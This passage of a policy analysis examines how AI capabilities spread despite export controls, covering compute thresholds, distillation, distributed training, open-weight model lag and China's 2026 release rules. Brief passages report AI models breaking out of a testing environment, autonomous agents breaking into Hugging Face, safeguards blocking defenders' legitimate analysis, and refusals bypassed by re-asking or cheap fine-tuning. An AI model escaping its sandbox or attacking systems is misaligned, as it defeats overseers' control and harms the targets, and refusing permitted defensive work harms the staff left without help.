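A delay of three and a half years would give hospitals and water companies time to do a lot of work. A one-year delay would be enough for the hospitals in the earlier example only if they started on the first day.

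The calculation leaves out several things that would lengthen the delay. It applies one rate to training runs of every size, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. Most of them came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the run. For runs of 10^16 operations, ten years of progress may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated. From the study's results, Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of about 2.2x a year for runs of 10^23 operations. At that rate, the fiftyfold fall would take nearly five years. But the study's experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so that rate is a very long extrapolation.

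Developers also need computing power for experiments, as well as for the final training run. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers may also not know the best methods, because leading companies have largely stopped publishing them. Secrecy holds followers back only for a while, though. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

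Accounting for improvements in chips shortens the estimated delay, because a developer with a fixed budget can do more operations each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with an efficiency gain of 3x a year, that cuts the wait from 3.6 years to 2.7. Better chips weaken a limit set in dollars or numbers of chips, but not one set in total processing performance, because a faster chip uses up more of that allowance.

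The public may also learn of the capability late. If the company tests its model privately for six months, defenders outside the company have six months less than the table shows.

To stop the delay from shrinking, a government would have to slow the research itself. Barnett (2026) accepts this in *The Closing Window*. He wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier development, and thinks any halt of more than a few months would require restricting some AI research, perhaps with regular interviews of leading researchers. Export licensing is much narrower, since it generally doesn't restrict published research.

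### Who gains from cheaper training

Cheaper training helps both leaders and followers. It lets more developers reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also lets each developer reach higher performance with the same money, which they call the *performance effect*.

If efficiency improves 6x a year, the follower with 2 × 10^24 operations can match the original model of the company with 10^26 after 2.2 years. By then the company's own methods are also fifty times more efficient. If the company has also expanded its training runs fivefold each year, the growth rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest runs, its newest model is trained with the equivalent of 1.7 × 10^29 operations at the original efficiency. The follower has gained the old capability but is further behind the company than it was at the start.

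The performance effect matters most in competition between states, where it favours whoever has the most chips. Terrorists need only a fixed capability, so the access effect matters most for them.

Leading developers' gains protect other people only if somebody turns them into defences. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a company with a stronger model can look for software flaws before attackers with a weaker one find them. Even if better models stopped helping, the company could run far more copies than the attackers. But somebody has to install the patches, and defenders need access to the strong model. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved US institutions, a hospital in Brazil could benefit only indirectly, through software those institutions had repaired.

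They are less hopeful about biology. A very capable protein model may not find a cure for an agent that somebody designed with a slightly worse model. A cure also needs trials, factories and time, which a lead in AI doesn't directly supply.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can save a follower much of the training. The follower sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions and records its answers. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict those answers word by word, using the same procedure as ordinary training. A good teacher can write out each step of a mathematical problem, while a web page may contain only the solution, so the student learns more from each word. The follower can also ask the teacher to mark the student's attempts or invent new exercises.

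In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, along with smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. It built many of these on Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares their scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
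| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About four billion tokens are enough for this kind of training. For the 32-billion-weight student, that takes roughly 8 × 10^20 operations, or about three weeks on one H100 if memory were no obstacle. No limit on clusters could prevent that. But the student was already a capable model. Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which for this size means about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, several thousand times more than the distillation. Distillation with this little compute therefore depends on someone having already trained a capable model and published its weights.

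Scores also fall as the student model gets smaller, slowly on MATH and quickly on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

#### What Anthropic reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies went through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

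MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The questions concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

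Anthropic did not publish any measurement of how much the three companies' models improved, and the best independent evidence is indirect. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens, and cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the data would have cost about $1 million, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it got only about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what the R1 students needed. Claude therefore probably doesn't explain most of DeepSeek's success, though a small number of answers can be worth more if the developer uses them to grade its own model.

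Epoch AI judges that distillation lets a company approach broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, which is worrying because a fixed dangerous capability may also be narrow. Safeguards should stop the teacher model from writing the most dangerous answers, so a student model would have to pick up general coding skill from it and learn the harmful application elsewhere.

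Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says Chinese companies owe much of their apparent progress to American models and need advanced chips to distil on a large scale. This conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which has long supported export controls. It is partly right, because 13 million exchanges are of little use to someone who cannot train a large student model. But as long as customers can query the best models, distillation also means that chip controls alone will delay the spread of capabilities by less than one would expect from the number of chips. A company can limit its best model to a few trusted customers, but it then loses its other sales.

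OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers, Just Security reports. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. The published export rules don't restrict ordinary model answers, so the main barrier is still the developers' own monitoring. Anthropic says it has built software to recognise distillation traffic, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing what it finds with other companies. A single question from a distiller can look harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of coordinated accounts are a clear sign of distillation.

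### Training over many separate sites

Slow connections are the main obstacle to training a model across scattered sites, because the chips have to combine their results every time the weights are updated. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange involves about two terabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If the chips need 20 seconds to compute each update, they would spend nearly 99 per cent of their time waiting.

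Sites can reduce this waiting by communicating less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for, say, 500 steps. The sites then exchange and average their changes, and start again from the average. In the example above, the chips would work for 10,000 seconds and wait for 1,600, losing only about 14 per cent of their time. Compressing the changes before sending them reduces the loss further. Google DeepMind researchers published one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. In tests on small models with eight groups of chips, it did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

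Averaging still wastes some work because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the wasted share tends to grow with the number of sites. Each site also has to hold the whole model, unless it splits the model with others over a slow connection. Holding a trillion-weight model takes around two hundred H100s at each site, which rules out a network of home computers.

Public training runs over the internet have so far been small. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, which had ten billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, which its developers in March 2026 called the largest run of this type, had 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or about a two-hundredth of 10^26.

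The gap to the frontier is bigger. The most advanced models of January 2025 took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If the largest runs then kept growing fivefold a year, they reached about 10^27 operations by late 2026, roughly 2,000 times as many as Covenant-72B took. Training runs over the internet grew at about the same pace, eightfold in the sixteen months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, so on this slim evidence the gap isn't closing.

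Large companies can already train a model across several of their own data centres, as Google said in 2023 it had done with Gemini Ultra. But those sites were large and visible, with fast private links between them, so splitting a run this way does little to hide it.

A state trying to evade a limit might set up about forty sites of 750 H100s each. Together they could do 10^26 operations in three months, or rather longer allowing for inefficiency. The November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together, but somebody first has to notice that they are linked. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, so that no site could hold a large model, or asking internet providers to look for the regular bursts of traffic that such training produces. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. Assembling 30,000 advanced chips unnoticed would probably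 be harder than connecting them.

### Small models built for one task

A general language model takes so much compute partly because it learns from text about everything. A model that learns only about proteins or warships can be much smaller. Pilz and colleagues note that the first AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the 10^26 threshold. One H100 could do that in about three days. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but make an exception for biological tools, such as a model that predicts how a virus's proteins interact with its host.

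President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tried to account for this by setting a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold would still have fallen below it by a factor of a thousand. Lowering the threshold further would cover ordinary university research without singling out the dangerous models, because a biological model's danger depends largely on its training data. For this reason, the training data for Evo 2, a large genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

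Protein design tools mostly help people who can already make and test the designs. An amateur would get more from a chatbot that can explain why an experiment failed, and so far such a chatbot needs a much larger model. Training compute is therefore a better guide to what novices can do with AI than to what skilled laboratories can do with it.

Military systems provide clearer examples. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces run models with only millions of weights on small Nvidia computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training software to pick out the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. No plausible limit on clusters would keep a state from training models like these. But each of these models does only one job, and the United States controls large clusters mainly because of models that can do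 many jobs.

### More computing at the time of use

A training threshold also ignores how long somebody runs the finished model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and usually do better with more time. A user can also run the same model again and again. If it has a 5 per cent chance of writing a working attack, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

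1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent.

Making many attempts and keeping one that succeeds works best where software can check the results. A user can easily run 50 attack programs against a test machine and discard the 49 that fail to break in, but testing 50 candidate pathogens would be much harder.

Using more compute when a model runs can partly replace training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research finding that a developer that uses ten to a hundred times more compute for training can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. Conversely, within limits, a model trained with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute might keep up by using ten times more each time it runs. Such a model could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and still do what a controlled one does.

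Limits on chips work better here than thresholds on training, because running thousands of copies for days takes a data centre, and the November 2026 rule covers running models as well as training them. But a group that needs only one good answer can get it on a couple of servers if it is willing to wait.

### Is a compute threshold still worth having?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which in 2024 outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 with more than twenty times as many weights.

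The example is a little less striking when measured in training operations, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Based on the published token counts, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, while Llama 3 8B, released seven months later, took about 7 × 10^23, still only about a fifth as many. Hooker would prefer thresholds that adjust to the models being released, combined with other measures of risk. Cohere had a commercial interest in lighter rules for developers, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

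Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more modest use of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is a crude measure of danger, but consider it practical because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start, outsiders can check the figure to some extent, and small companies never come near the threshold. They would use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. What happens to each of those models would then depend on tests of what it can do.

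The two positions are largely compatible, since Hooker mainly objects to a fixed number that settles the matter by itself. ECCN 4E091, the 2025 control on weights, was closer to what she criticises than to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because BIS could require a licence without finding that a model could do anything dangerous. Gupta and Reddie would go further and base export controls on regularly updated tests of what systems can do. Such tests would catch the small targeting model, but only if its developer handed it over. A threshold is much more convenient because officials can apply it before the model exists.

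The threshold seems worth keeping as a first filter for general models. The most capable ones still come from the largest training runs, and no other measure is available as early. But it cannot identify small biological or military models, and it becomes a worse filter for any particular danger as training requires less compute. If the compute required falls sixfold each year, a threshold meant to keep covering a capability that first took 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Each reduction would subject many more companies to it. The effective threshold in the 2025 rule would instead have risen with the best open models.

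## Open-weight models and whether they defeat the controls

The easiest way to get a capability is to download a model that someone else has trained and published, which doesn't require stealing a file, smuggling chips or paying for a training run. Controls on closed weights wouldn't stop capabilities from spreading if published models were just as good, so the controls' effectiveness depends largely on how far published models lag behind closed ones.

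### Measuring the lag

Most evaluators take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the months between them. In May 2026 Epoch AI did this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. It had earlier put the average at three months.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking alone, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, compared models overall, and the National Law Review summarises its findings. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported the newest figure in October, a lag of six to seven months on a separate index of cyber ability.

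| Evaluator | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
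| Epoch AI, October | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The two institutes agree about GLM-5.2 more closely than the table suggests. CAISI judged it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and AISI matched it with the same model on short tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 just over four months later, in mid-June. The gap approaches six months only if it is measured to CAISI's judgement in July.

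Some of the other differences come from what the evaluators asked the models to do. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption, and ten attempts at the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, but in the long attack it kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or failed to keep track of a long plan. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

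Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and found that the public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would bring Epoch AI's estimate of four months close to CAISI's eight. But private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

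The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, a leading open model from April 2026, a range of about 148 to 159 on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158, so Kimi K2.6 could be level with either.

A lag can also be measured only for abilities that open models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that score until one did. AISI likewise cautions that its figure of four to seven months doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

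How well Kimi K3, from July 2026, compares with other models depends heavily on the test. It ranks highly for coding, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it only 32 per cent on a benchmark of writing attack programs, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models reached between steps 28 and 29.

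The evidence for 2026 suggests that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to eight months. The more recent cyber results fall in the upper half of that range, so an open model's reputation for coding is a poor guide to how useful it is to an attacker.

### What a publisher can't take back

A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, screen their requests with separate software, close accounts, repair weaknesses and withdraw the model. According to AISI, it permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official copy eventually came down, but others still circulate widely.

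The publisher can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with very little data and for less than a dollar. He also cites a 2025 AISI finding that the methods meant to prevent such tampering fail within minutes. The 2024 experiment also worked on a closed model, through a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Unlike the publisher of open weights, a closed developer can screen fine-tuning requests or end the service.

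In the 2026 tests, the evaluators barely needed to tamper with the models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past these refusals just by asking again.

Refusals still matter when people use a model without altering it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A model with stronger refusals would deter a casual criminal and protect a business whose software agent reads a malicious web page, but it would do little to stop a group with the skill to retrain it.

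Publishers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden ability for someone to unlock. Anyone who wants the ability must then teach it to the model, which takes suitable data and more expertise than removing a refusal. This is probably the most durable safeguard publishers have. Knowledge of particular biological viruses is easier to leave out than hacking ability, because a model that is very good at repairing software already has most of the knowledge needed to attack it.

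### The hardware it takes

Kimi K3 has a reported 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, or half a byte, they take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The weights alone fill eighteen 80-gigabyte H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers have enough memory for both the weights and the text the model is working on. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each, a single eight-chip server is enough.

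Memory is a bigger obstacle to running open-weight models than computation. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, Chinese developers often use mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a small fraction of the model's weights for each token. All the weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

| Amount of computing power | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
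|---|---|---|
| Enough to run one copy of Kimi K3 | 24 | 380,000 |
| Limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule | 760 | 12 million |
| Yearly small-order limit in the 2025 Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | 26.9 million |

A Chinese company could rent 24 H100s in Johor and use only about a thirtieth of what the remote-access rule allows without a licence. The rule doesn't apply to a customer in Texas or Lyon. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, all 24 would cost about $70 an hour. Smaller open models need far less computing power, and Gomes notes that free software already lets people run compressed versions on home computers.

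### The case that controls are futile

People who think open-weight models make the controls pointless can argue as follows:

1. Within months of a closed model's release, somebody publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things.
2. No US export rule stops the publisher, because the rules exclude published weights and the publisher is usually Chinese.
3. Anyone who wants the capability can download the model and run it on a few servers.
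4. So controlling closed weights and large clusters achieves nothing.

The point about the publisher is true of the finished file, but the publisher first had to train the model. Chip controls affect training, and they appear to have delayed Chinese developers by months and cost them a lot of money. Some publishers also depend on American models. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If he is right, Anthropic's control over its user accounts also affects what Moonshot can publish.

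Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. That seems correct, because export licensing can keep chips from a company that hasn't yet trained its model, but it can't stop the spread of a file that thousands of people have already copied.

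Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at writing attack programs, so the claim that open models soon do "the same things" is too strong for hacking. But this gap protects people only until an open model closes it. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so at the lag AISI measured, an open model would be expected to match it between August and November. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, but by Epoch AI's measure it was at the level closed models had reached around January or February. Open models may be taking longer than usual to match an unusually big jump.

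Even if the open equivalent arrives on time, the controls may still have helped. If hospitals need twelve months to secure themselves and start at once, a lag of four to seven months leaves them exposed for five to eight months. That is still a poor result, but better than the twelve months of exposure they would face if attackers had the capability from the first day.

However, the lag limits what a control on closed weights can achieve. Suppose an open model will match a new closed model six months after its release. Thieves who take the closed weights on release day get the capability six months earlier than if they had to wait for the open model. Perfect security or an export rule for closed weights can therefore delay them by at most six months. A control on clusters can delay them longer, because it can slow down whoever trains the open model.

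#### The need for many chips

Defenders of the controls can also reply that a few servers support only small operations. If 24 H100s can run 100 hacking agents at once, a campaign with 10,000 agents would need 2,400 H100s, or 38 million TPP, which is more than three times the remote-access limit.

The reply works well against a state that is short of chips and wants to use AI throughout its army and security services, but less well against criminals, who can buy answers from a commercial host without renting whole servers. One of AISI's long runs at the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for either of the two Claude models AISI priced. Ten thousand such V4 Pro runs would cost about $12,000. V4 Pro didn't get very far in the simulation, but cheap attempts partly make up for a low success rate. The host could at least notice the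 traffic and close the account.

The objection that open models make the controls futile is strongest when a small group wants one fixed capability and needs only a few good answers, such as help with a pathogen. Once an open model can give that help, export controls on weights and clusters can't keep it from the group. The objection is much weaker for competition between states, where being months behind and short of chips is still a disadvantage.

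### What to do about open release

The debate over open-weight models intensified in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to American models at a fraction of their cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 24 July, companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict these models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counts 77 signatories, and Axios lists Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among them.

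The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models, keep prices down and make customers less dependent on one supplier. They accept that a publisher loses control of its weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company's staff. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

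An incident that same month supports the point about defenders. Autonomous agents, later found to be OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When its staff tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers. This is only one case, and closed developers could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders less restricted versions of their models.

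#### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement the company published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret for its army.

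He also worries about misuse of open models in cyberattacks and biological attacks. But he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop such attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is clearly right. He would instead keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

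Amodei disputes the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expects that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants each model tested to settle the question. He admits that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese government would have to agree to it, which he thinks it might do for biological weapons.

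David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that because Anthropic sells its models to the US government and military, its objection is to capability in the wrong state's hands. The firm's view is that this may be good American policy but isn't an argument about safety.

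That criticism applies to Amodei's fear of authoritarian states but not to his fear of engineered viruses, which would be as dangerous to China as to anyone. The suspicion about motives applies to both sides, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones. Amodei also doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails its test. Mandatory testing would amount to a ban on some open models if the government could stop their release, and would only warn people if it couldn't.

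#### Three other proposals

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more American open models. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute wants Congress to grant it only to companies that promise to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests.

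The models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that the range between the two may be narrow. The proposal also conflicts with the goal of delay, because an American open model that beats the best Chinese one shortens the lag. The conflict would be smaller if companies published models that were better at ordinary work but no better at attack.

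Gomes would accept that weights circulate and put the safeguards into the hardware. Chips would generate proof of what software they were running, computing power without such proof would be limited, and an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate would oversee the system. He argues that many poorer countries can't train their own models and depend on open ones. His scheme addresses this fairness concern better than a ban would. But millions of chips without these features are already in use, and running Kimi K3 takes only 24 of them, so for years the scheme would do little about small groups.

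*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on how risky the model is. By the end of 2026, the best-known Chinese developer had adopted a version of this.

### The change in China

Chinese developers had published very little about safety before 2026. DeepSeek was one of seventeen Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments around the end of 2024, according to researchers quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*. When it released V3.2 a year later, its documentation didn't mention any safety tests. SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found that only 3.6 per cent had published safety results, according to a Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

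#### The draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence and critical infrastructure, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that the ban would also cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

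Other advanced models would need a licence. ChinaTalk sets out three tests, any one of which would be enough:

- **Training compute of at least 10^26 operations.** This is the number BIS used in 2025. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- **At least two trillion weights.** Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3.
- **A place in the world's top ten.** The ranking could be for overall performance, a special skill, safety, training efficiency or even how often people use the model. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

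China's proposed export controls would cover model weights, source code and training methods, but would exempt technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI would get simplified treatment, such as automatic licences. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

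The rules could therefore be either a formality or a serious barrier for new open models. The ministries required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to publishing weights. Public consultation ran until 15 November, which gave companies a reason to publish large models before the rules became final.

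One reason the commerce ministry gave for the controls was the misuse of AI against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. ChinaTalk suggests that they are also meant to protect Chinese companies' inventions. That second aim could lead officials to restrict a harmless model because it is valuable, and to care less about a dangerous one that is easy to copy.

#### What the companies did

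Several companies changed their releases within weeks. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, although the Qwen series is among the most downloaded in the world. Z.ai had already carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, and had warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

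The companies had reasons besides the draft rules. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a testing environment at AISI. Outside testers will have to measure how much worse the new models are at carrying out attacks. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive material from training is a good compromise, but says no method can eliminate the risk.

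DeepSeek published its own conditions on 3 December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company will apply separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Inc. Russia gives further details of each:

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
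|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee; perhaps a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Documented evidence of a safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show the margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit the dangerous ability. It will test models intended for download without its online service's filters, since downloaders won't have them. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval for the online service doesn't cover download, and the company hasn't said that it will withhold any particular model.

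This is a change from DeepSeek's position in July, when its founder told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to Russian accounts cited in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

### Could publishers do what export rules cannot?

A developer can keep a model's weights from spreading only before it publishes them. The US government can't require a Chinese company to withhold weights, but the company can choose to, and the Chinese government can order it to. If Chinese developers withhold their most dangerous models, open-weight models will lag further behind the frontier without any US rule, and hospitals will have more time to prepare.

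DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with others, so they would restrict the newest capabilities better than they would stop a particular one from spreading. Suppose a closed model learns to break into hospital networks in April, and DeepSeek trains an equally skilled model in October. By then the best closed models have improved, so DeepSeek's model is in L2 and doesn't have to meet the strictest condition. If Moonshot publishes a slightly better model in November, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and needs only the standard checks, though it is as dangerous to hospitals as before. BIS's 2025 control on weights also weakened whenever someone published a better open model. DeepSeek's ethics committee could still refuse an L2 model, but the company admits that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement.

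Voluntary restraint also has to hold at every company that could publish. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with capable open-weight models. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of withholding some dangerous model, the chance that all seven would do so is

0.9^7 ≈ 48 per cent.

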